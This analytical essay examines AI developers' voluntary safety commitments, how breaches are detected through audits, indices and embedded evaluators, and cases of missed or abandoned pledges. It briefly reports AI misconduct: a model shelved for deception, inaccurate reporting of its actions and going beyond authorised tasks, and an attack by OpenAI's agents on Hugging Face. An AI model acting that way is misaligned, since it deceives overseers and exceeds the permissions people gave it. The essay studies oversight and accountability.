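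*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a more hopeful model. Developers in the model can promise to act safely or openly decline, and only those that break a promise face a penalty. A commitment takes effect only if both parties make it. Han and colleagues favour this approach over punishing all risk-taking because some risks are worth taking for society.

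In the main example, unsafe development is 50% faster than safe development. Society and individual developers then want different things only when the chance that unsafe development ends in a setback is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, unsafe development is better for everyone, and above it, developers choose safety on their own.

Voluntary commitments produced good outcomes across all three ranges, but a sanction backed every one of them. Either the other party slowed the violator down, losing some of its own speed, or an outside institution did. The model also includes developers that promise safety and never deliver it, and the Accord has no defence against them. Other developers in the model keep their promise but leave it to someone else to punish violators, and the Accord gives everyone a reason to do the same.

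### Reputation and the Race to the Top

Members may also gain from complying because other people reward them for it. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* described Anthropic's aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He adds that this mechanism works best for the leading company, which creates a tension, because staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

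Reputation can be added to the repeated game by supposing that a record of compliance is worth an extra 1 per cycle until somebody exposes a breach. If one breach in four is noticed, the weight a company must place on the next cycle to keep complying falls from 0.8 to 0.73. If a breach is obvious at once, a company will comply whenever the reputational reward is at least as large as the temptation, even if its rivals never retaliate. So the Race to the Top should work best for practices that are cheap and easy to see.

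Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, make the opposing argument. They think many companies would prefer safer development than competition allows. But when one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, the others cut theirs too because they expect to fall behind otherwise. Each company acts sensibly, but they all end up with riskier systems and roughly the same positions in the race. They call this a collective action problem.

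They identify five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage from exploiting others, and a large loss when everyone defects. These factors interact. With the payoffs used earlier, trust cannot make cooperation worthwhile in a game played only once, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other developer does. But if lost customers or fines reduce the payoff from exploiting a careful rival from 5 to 2, a developer should cooperate if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

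Reputation could cause such a reduction, but Askell and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that it will work through customers. Most buyers cannot tell how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought it, and customers have little reason to pay extra to protect them. Recruits are probably better judges, since many know the field from the inside. Amodei's claim is therefore more plausible for hiring than for sales, but his evidence is his own recollection, and he gives no count of how often rivals followed.

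One recent case supports him. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). But copying an announcement is easier than giving outsiders real access.

A developer loses much more by slowing down, and here the evidence favours Askell and colleagues. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they said that no lab was in a position to slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". They may have exaggerated, since they wanted governments to act, but many of them see that pressure in their jobs every day.

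Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence. In November 2026 it announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which set back its own work when no rival had agreed to do the same. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). The wait Anthropic accepts voluntarily is about a fifth as long as the one it would accept if the law also bound its competitors, as one would expect in a collective action problem.

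In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, which he treats as an optimistic case, the waiting periods would add up to just 12 weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day waiting period, but this is weak evidence that developers benefit from restraint. Investors may have welcomed the prospect of a law that slows every developer, or been relieved that the wait was so short. A better test is whether OpenAI, Google or xAI adopts a waiting period before any law requires one. Another is whether Anthropic lengthens its wait if no other developer follows, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step.

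## Finding out whether a member has broken its promise

An agreement without sanctions holds better when signatories notice more of each other's breaches, which depends on the evidence they can see. Roughly from weakest to strongest, that evidence consists of the company's own statements, outsiders' scores of its public documents, external audits, assessments by evaluators working inside the company, and reports by its staff. The evidence is stronger when the observer is closer to what the company does. The company controls most of that access, though it has the least control over what its own employees know.

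### The company's own word

A company's statements can show that it published a policy on a certain date, hired a named auditor or failed at something. Admissions of failure deserve the most weight, because companies rarely make them up.

A member's reassurances deserve little weight. In 2024 Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, claimed that the company had not kept its pledge to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Sam Altman later reaffirmed the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, but that did not show that OpenAI had kept it. Monthly figures for the computing power used in safety work would have been evidence, but only OpenAI could have supplied them.

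The main exception is a promise to publish something. If a company promises to publish a safety framework by February and nobody can find one in March, the absence is good evidence that the company broke its promise.

### Scoring the public record

Outsiders can compare what a company publishes with its promise, clause by clause. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. The seventh commitment, for instance, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

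The researchers used only material the companies had released by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read policies, model documentation and blog posts, then ran a standard query through the search tool Perplexity for each company and indicator to catch anything they had missed. Two researchers separately scored each pair of company and indicator, and the whole group settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs (75.6%), which is modest given that two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Vague wording in the commitments was a main source of disagreement.

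The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it.

Scores varied even more between commitments. The average for watermarking and other ways to mark AI-made content was 92%, but many companies earned those points by default because they make no audio or image models. The lowest average, 17%, was for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero, and none met all three indicators. (The paper's results section puts this average at 22.9%, but its company counts work out at 17%.)

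A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which does not prove a breach. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did. A company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories barely develop models of their own.

A score of zero is more worrying when a compliant company would be likely to publish its evidence. Suppose half of all companies keep a promise, and no company that breaks it publishes false proof. If only one compliant company in ten would publish, a zero lowers the chance that a company complied from 50% to 47%. If nine in ten would, the chance falls to 9%. The commitment to secure model weights is probably closer to the first case. The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws is closer to the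 second, because a company has to publicize a bounty to get reports. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and those zeros are more worrying than the ones for security.

A positive score can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though it encrypts messages end to end, which prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation in them.

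The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with a mean of 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This gap is weak evidence that membership makes companies keep their promises, because the Forum only admits companies that build frontier models and already have a record on safety. Its members probably had more to publish before they joined. All six also signed the commitments in the first round, in July 2023. The seventh company in that round, Inflection, scored only 37%, but it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft by the time it was scored, so comparing it with the other six reveals little about the effect of membership.

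Membership also raises a company's score directly, because one indicator is whether the company belongs to a forum that shares information on risks. That explains only about 3 points of the 34-point gap. The Forum may still have helped, since it publishes technical reports on how to carry out such commitments. A better test would score what Amazon and Meta had published before they joined in May 2024, score their publications again a year later, and compare the change with the change at similar companies that stayed out.

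The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is broader and more recent. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The Institute's staff gathered public documents, press reports and answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades.

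| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

These grades express the reviewers' opinion of how responsibly a company behaves, so an F does not prove that a company broke a promise. A company that had promised very little could keep every promise and still fail. A few indicators concern commitments, including those in the Seoul text, but another gives credit for answering the Institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a position on policy. The company-by-company evidence behind the grades is more useful for identifying a breach, because a checker can compare it with a particular clause.

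The main weakness, which the Future of Life Institute concedes, is that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points to a contradiction between Anthropic's top grade and the questions it faces about a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic's military work, but an average over six domains can hide a serious failing in one of them.

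Results also depend heavily on which questions the scorers choose. In the White House study, OpenAI came first and IBM got 53%. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic ranking of what developers disclose, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and OpenAI ranked in the middle. The index's average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the index's researchers had changed the criteria and added companies, so the fall does not prove that the same companies disclosed less.

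### External audits

An external reviewer can test whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on how people used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. A scorer using a checklist would have recorded only that Anthropic had published a risk report.

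An audit is limited to the questions both sides agreed on, and the company decides what the auditor sees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or provide additional evidence for them, which leaves the company to choose the claims. The company often has some control over publication too. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post reporting the results.

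An auditor may also censor itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) admits that METR's need for good working relationships with companies led it to challenge fewer redactions than it might have and, in some cases, to refrain from making an unflattering claim. METR also offered participating companies a "silent exit", so a company's absence from the report doesn't show that METR never looked at it. METR at least disclosed these compromises, which makes its report less worrying than audits that disclose none.

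Outsiders can judge an auditor's independence by asking who appointed it, who pays it, who decides what it sees, and who can stop it from publishing. The AI Safety Index survey now has questions for companies about some of this, including evaluators' financial ties to the company and commercial dependence on it.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can follow up on things nobody thought to include in an audit contract. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei pledged in September 2026 to give outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and promised to match it.

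Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed editorial freedom for the evaluators. But according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October.

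Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, come fairly close to the pledge. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about a few subjects. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

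METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examine narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out most of the terms, and the Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes further limits.

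| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to | Two reports; OpenAI cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
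| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and model versions from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | No public results about models in internal use only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

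OpenAI has not matched the pledge so far. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

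Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For anyone trying to enforce a commitment, this is the most serious gap. The assessments may still find dangerous behaviour in a model, which is valuable. But OpenAI could break a promise about testing or release, and all four teams could miss it even if they did excellent work.

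ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the Accord. Zvi finds this plausible, mainly because the Accord's audit clause requires much less than Altman had promised.

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic could presumably remove its evaluators. Amodei now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, and such a law could let someone else appoint them.

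Less is public about who pays the evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators must be economically independent of the company they assess, but this is hard to judge without knowing what the company pays them and what other business they do with it. Faculty, which Anthropic announced in September as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Zvi thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work. The evaluation contracts should at least disclose the fee, any other payments in the past two years, and who can end the arrangement.

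Even a fully independent team may be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects such a team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents.

Suppose the team can check one in ten of a company's test records, chosen at random. The team has an 88% chance of seeing at least one skipped test if the company skipped 20, but only a 10% chance if it skipped one. A small team is therefore likely to detect repeated skipping but will usually miss a single lapse. These chances are lower if the company chooses which records the team sees.

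Limited time affected the inquiry into the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that one of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report, although the researchers said that their main conclusions remained. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation.

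### Reports by staff

Employees can reveal breaches that don't appear in public documents or audit files, because they hear why a test was cut short or who overruled the team that wanted it. Shortly before the November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, later described auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He said he had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

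Outsiders can compare the three dismissed employees' central claim, that the access falls well short of the pledge, with the published terms, and it holds up. That check matters because the three may have a grievance about losing their jobs. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators, so they also have an interest in portraying its rules on access as too strict. Staff reports are most useful as leads that somebody then confirms. A dated document or a second employee with direct knowledge makes the case much stronger.

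Companies can control what employees disclose through contracts, pay and the threat of dismissal. The Decoder reports that until May 2024, OpenAI had clauses that required employees to keep silent and allowed the company to revoke stock options it had already granted. Under a newer restriction on embedded evaluators, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would make it easier for employees to speak freely.

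### Deciding what the evidence shows

A review of the evidence may find a breach, a delay, unclear wording in the commitment or too little evidence to judge, and each calls for a different response. Three questions, asked in this order, distinguish these cases.

1. Did the text in force at the time require a specific act by a specific date? If a fair reader could say that it did not, the finding is *unclear text*. Ask the company in writing which reading it accepts, and hold it to that reading from then on.
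2. Is there direct evidence of whether the company did it? If not, the finding is *missing evidence*. Silence counts against a company only if it had promised to publish. Request the proof by a set date, and put any refusal on record.
3. If the company has not done it, has it set a new date, shown progress, and held back whatever the promise was meant to hold back? If so, the finding is a *delay*. If not, it is a *breach*.

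A company that misses a deadline has broken its promise about the date, but the other members can set a new deadline before they consider a penalty. Suppose a developer promised three months of testing before each release, and the tests take four. The developer is late if it postpones the release to finish them, but in breach if it releases the model after three months with the tests unfinished. One extension is usually enough, because a company that can keep moving the date can avoid complying indefinitely.

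A false accusation can end a working agreement, so a finding of breach should rest on a dated document, an admission or two independent sources.

| Case | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 signatory has published nothing on weight security | Missing evidence | It never promised to publish this |
| On 1 January 2027 nobody outside an Accord signatory knows whether it has hired an auditor | Missing evidence | The December statement required the hiring but no announcement of it |
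| An Accord signatory's model breaks into an outside system once | Unclear text | The clause may promise only controls, not perfect results |
| A Seoul signatory publishes its framework two months late, having announced the new date and released no new model in between | Delay | It missed the deadline but delivered, and nothing escaped the framework |
| A Seoul signatory lets the deadline pass, sets no new date and never publishes | Breach | Publication was the promise |

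OpenAI's pledge on embedded evaluators is harder to classify. Approved lists of staff and engagements of six weeks or four months do not fit any ordinary reading of "ongoing, employee-like access". But Altman apparently set no deadline, and OpenAI says it expects to go further. For now the finding is "unclear text", because the timing is unclear, and the right response is to ask OpenAI for a date. If OpenAI replies that the November terms are all Altman meant, the finding becomes a breach.

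## What happened when AI developers missed or dropped commitments

Between February 2025 and February 2026, AI developers missed a joint deadline, released a leading model without its safety report, and withdrew a pledge to pause. The missed deadline is the easiest to judge.

### The Seoul deadline of February 2025

The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which began on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined the original 16 after the Seoul summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies had published a policy around the deadline, and METR repeated the count in December 2025.

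| Published a frontier safety policy? | Signatories |
|---|---|
| By about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft at the deadline, full policy in August 2025 | xAI |
| Nothing at the deadline, policy by December 2025 | Nvidia |
| Only a related document | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
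| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Some companies in the first row were well ahead of the deadline. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Meta published its first policy only about a week before the deadline, so the fixed date probably made some difference.

A framework can lack the thresholds or the promise to stop that the Seoul text requires. METR also found in its December count that nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR's categories do not match the Seoul text exactly, and METR checked whether each element was present, not how strong it was. On this count, only six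 of the 20 signatories had a policy at the end of 2025 that plausibly covered the central promise.

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, published a tracker within days of the deadline. It found that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten include Meta and xAI, which had both published something, so the figure does not mean that ten companies published nothing.

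xAI responded to the deadline with a draft and a new date. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a review of The Midas Project's findings, writes that the draft consisted largely of placeholders. xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The fuller policy came out in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

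Mistral defended itself in more general terms after it received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index of July 2026. It replied that its models are open weight, so the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need (quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). But Mistral signed a promise to publish a framework, and the Seoul text has no exception for open models, though their openness may be a good reason for Mistral to write a different kind of framework from OpenAI's.

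The other signatories do not seem to have objected publicly, and neither host government removed any company from the list. As of June 2026, the log on the UK and Republic of Korea governments' page shows one change to the list since the summit. The governments added companies on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

The six companies without a policy are not equally at fault. 01.AI and MiniMax joined late, which is a better excuse for missing the deadline than for still having no policy ten months later. Inflection had lost most of its staff before the Seoul summit. Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu have less of an excuse. They had almost nine months to prepare and still had no policy on METR's list ten months after the deadline, which is a breach on any ordinary reading.

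xAI's policy did not settle matters either. It barred the company from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models are honest under pressure. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

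xAI has since rewritten its framework at least twice. It presented the 30 December version as compliant with California's new transparency law (xAI, 2025) and warned readers of the June version to expect "significant changes" as its models improve (xAI, 2026).

### Google's missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised at least three times to report on its most capable models. Under the 2023 White House commitments, it agreed to report on every significant public release of a model more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. The reports would cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, and again in Seoul.

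In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. *Google breaks its promises*, published in the newsletter Transformer on 28 March, drew attention to the omission and noted that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement. It also pointed out that without a report, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run the tests at all.

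Google DeepMind told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had not published one, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google also did not answer when they asked whether government institutes in Britain or the United States had evaluated the model. Under the Seoul text, companies should explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all", so Google could have complied by saying that none did, but not by leaving the question unanswered.

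The card came out weeks after the release. Tech Times' *Google DeepMind Slammed by Protesters Over Broken AI Safety Promise* (2025) reports that critics found it vague. The card mentioned third-party testing without naming the testers or describing their methods. Google had also labelled the model "experimental", but that is a weak defence because the White House text covers public releases and the public could already use the model.

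PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, staged a mock trial near Google DeepMind's London offices and then organised an open letter, which 60 British parliamentarians signed. TIME reported on 29 August that the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They asked Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and on cooperation with government testers, and to give a specific timeline, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. This reply mostly addressed testing, but the main complaint was about publishing the results on time.

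Whether Google broke its promise depends on when the report was due. The White House text requires a report "for" each release but sets no date, so Google can argue that it complied by publishing one. Its critics can argue that a safety report is supposed to inform people deciding whether to use a model, and it cannot do that weeks after they have started. The critics have the better reading of the purpose, but the wording leaves Google a defence that adding "on or before the day of release" would have removed.

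Several other signatories were in no position to complain, because their own safety reporting was also open to criticism. Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI had published its safety report for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product earlier that year, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. In July, xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

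Google faced a similar dispute in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes that when The Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing ones applied. It later added that it had done more tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and The Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, people used that model for seven days before Google published its model card.

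British officials still cannot require developers to act differently. In October 2026 a House of Commons committee questioned four developers. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's policy head would not endorse a binding legal framework and said the company's priority was to work on standards. The AI Security Institute's director told the same committee that the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, even one the institute considers dangerous.

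### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to putting a matching safeguard in place or pausing if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever the safeguards were inadequate. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, quoting Axios, reports that Anthropic would now delay a potentially catastrophic model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

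Anthropic disclosed the change itself by publishing the new version, and senior staff defended it. Gallagher sets out two of their reasons. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

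Karnofsky's argument deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons gives a borderline result. If "yes" means months without a new product while competitors carry on, the people interpreting the result have a strong reason to answer "no". It is easier for them to be honest if "yes" leads only to a public report and some extra safeguards. But any threshold with serious consequences for the developer creates this pressure, including one set by law. Another solution would have been to keep the pause and let outsiders interpret the test.

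Under the new condition, version 3.0 also releases Anthropic from its pledge when developers are close together, which is when the pledge would matter most. A company that pauses then risks falling behind, and the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, because it will probably still be ahead afterwards. Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant.

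Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in July 2024, arguing that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, since investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that cut into returns. Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, but she worries that if the developer with the strongest safety reputation minimises its commitments, others are likely to do the same. She adds that Anthropic wrote a separate and much less detailed framework to satisfy California's law, so its detailed promises were never legally binding.

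#### Is revising a policy a breach?

Anthropic defected from its earlier pledge by abandoning a commitment, but it did not breach its policy, because version 2 allowed revisions and Anthropic announced the change openly.

The Seoul commitments are a separate promise that Anthropic cannot revise alone. The Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it gives reasons in public, which Anthropic did, so publishing version 3.0 was probably not a breach. But the text's promise to stop has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind, so using version 3.0 to release a model above an intolerable threshold would be a breach. Anthropic could avoid that breach by raising the threshold first, so a checker should compare the thresholds in successive versions as well as the rules on pausing.

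Other signatories had already moved in the same direction. Google said in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some safeguards only if other developers adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added its escape clause two months later. By July 2026, Axios reported, the AI Safety Index reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter rules, but anyone can check their claim against the published policies.

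Anthropic has not restored the pledge, but it now wants the law to impose something similar on all developers. In November 2026 Amodei called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. This fits Kaplan's explanation, because a law would remove the competitive disadvantage he complained about.

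Amodei did make one new promise in that essay: Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out. The promise includes no test, date or outside judge, so it is much harder to check than the pledge Anthropic dropped.

### Costly restraint that no agreement required

Two decisions in late 2026 seem to be counterexamples. OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

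OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). An OpenAI vice-president later told British MPs that the decision was evidence that "we are not racing to the bottom" (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*).

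This case is decent evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a product, but weak evidence that agreements work. The news came out on 28 September, a day before executives signed the Accord, and the Accord does not require companies to hold back dangerous models. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but Jain cited OpenAI's own standard for release, not a Seoul threshold.

OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to pause the release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model that would continue a project without asking permission and use external tools when that was unsafe. Few businesses would want to give such a model access to their systems. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product.

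Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as ordinary quality control, because the model did not exist yet. But no agreement required this delay either, and Anthropic had other reasons for it. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to adopt, so the delay also supports a campaign for rules that would bind his competitors. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, so it could afford the delay.

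A six-week delay is also a modest sacrifice at Anthropic's current speed. METR estimated, according to KTVU, that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. Anthropic delayed only the start of one training run, but even if it had stopped all work for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would at that rate bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the 2025 pace.

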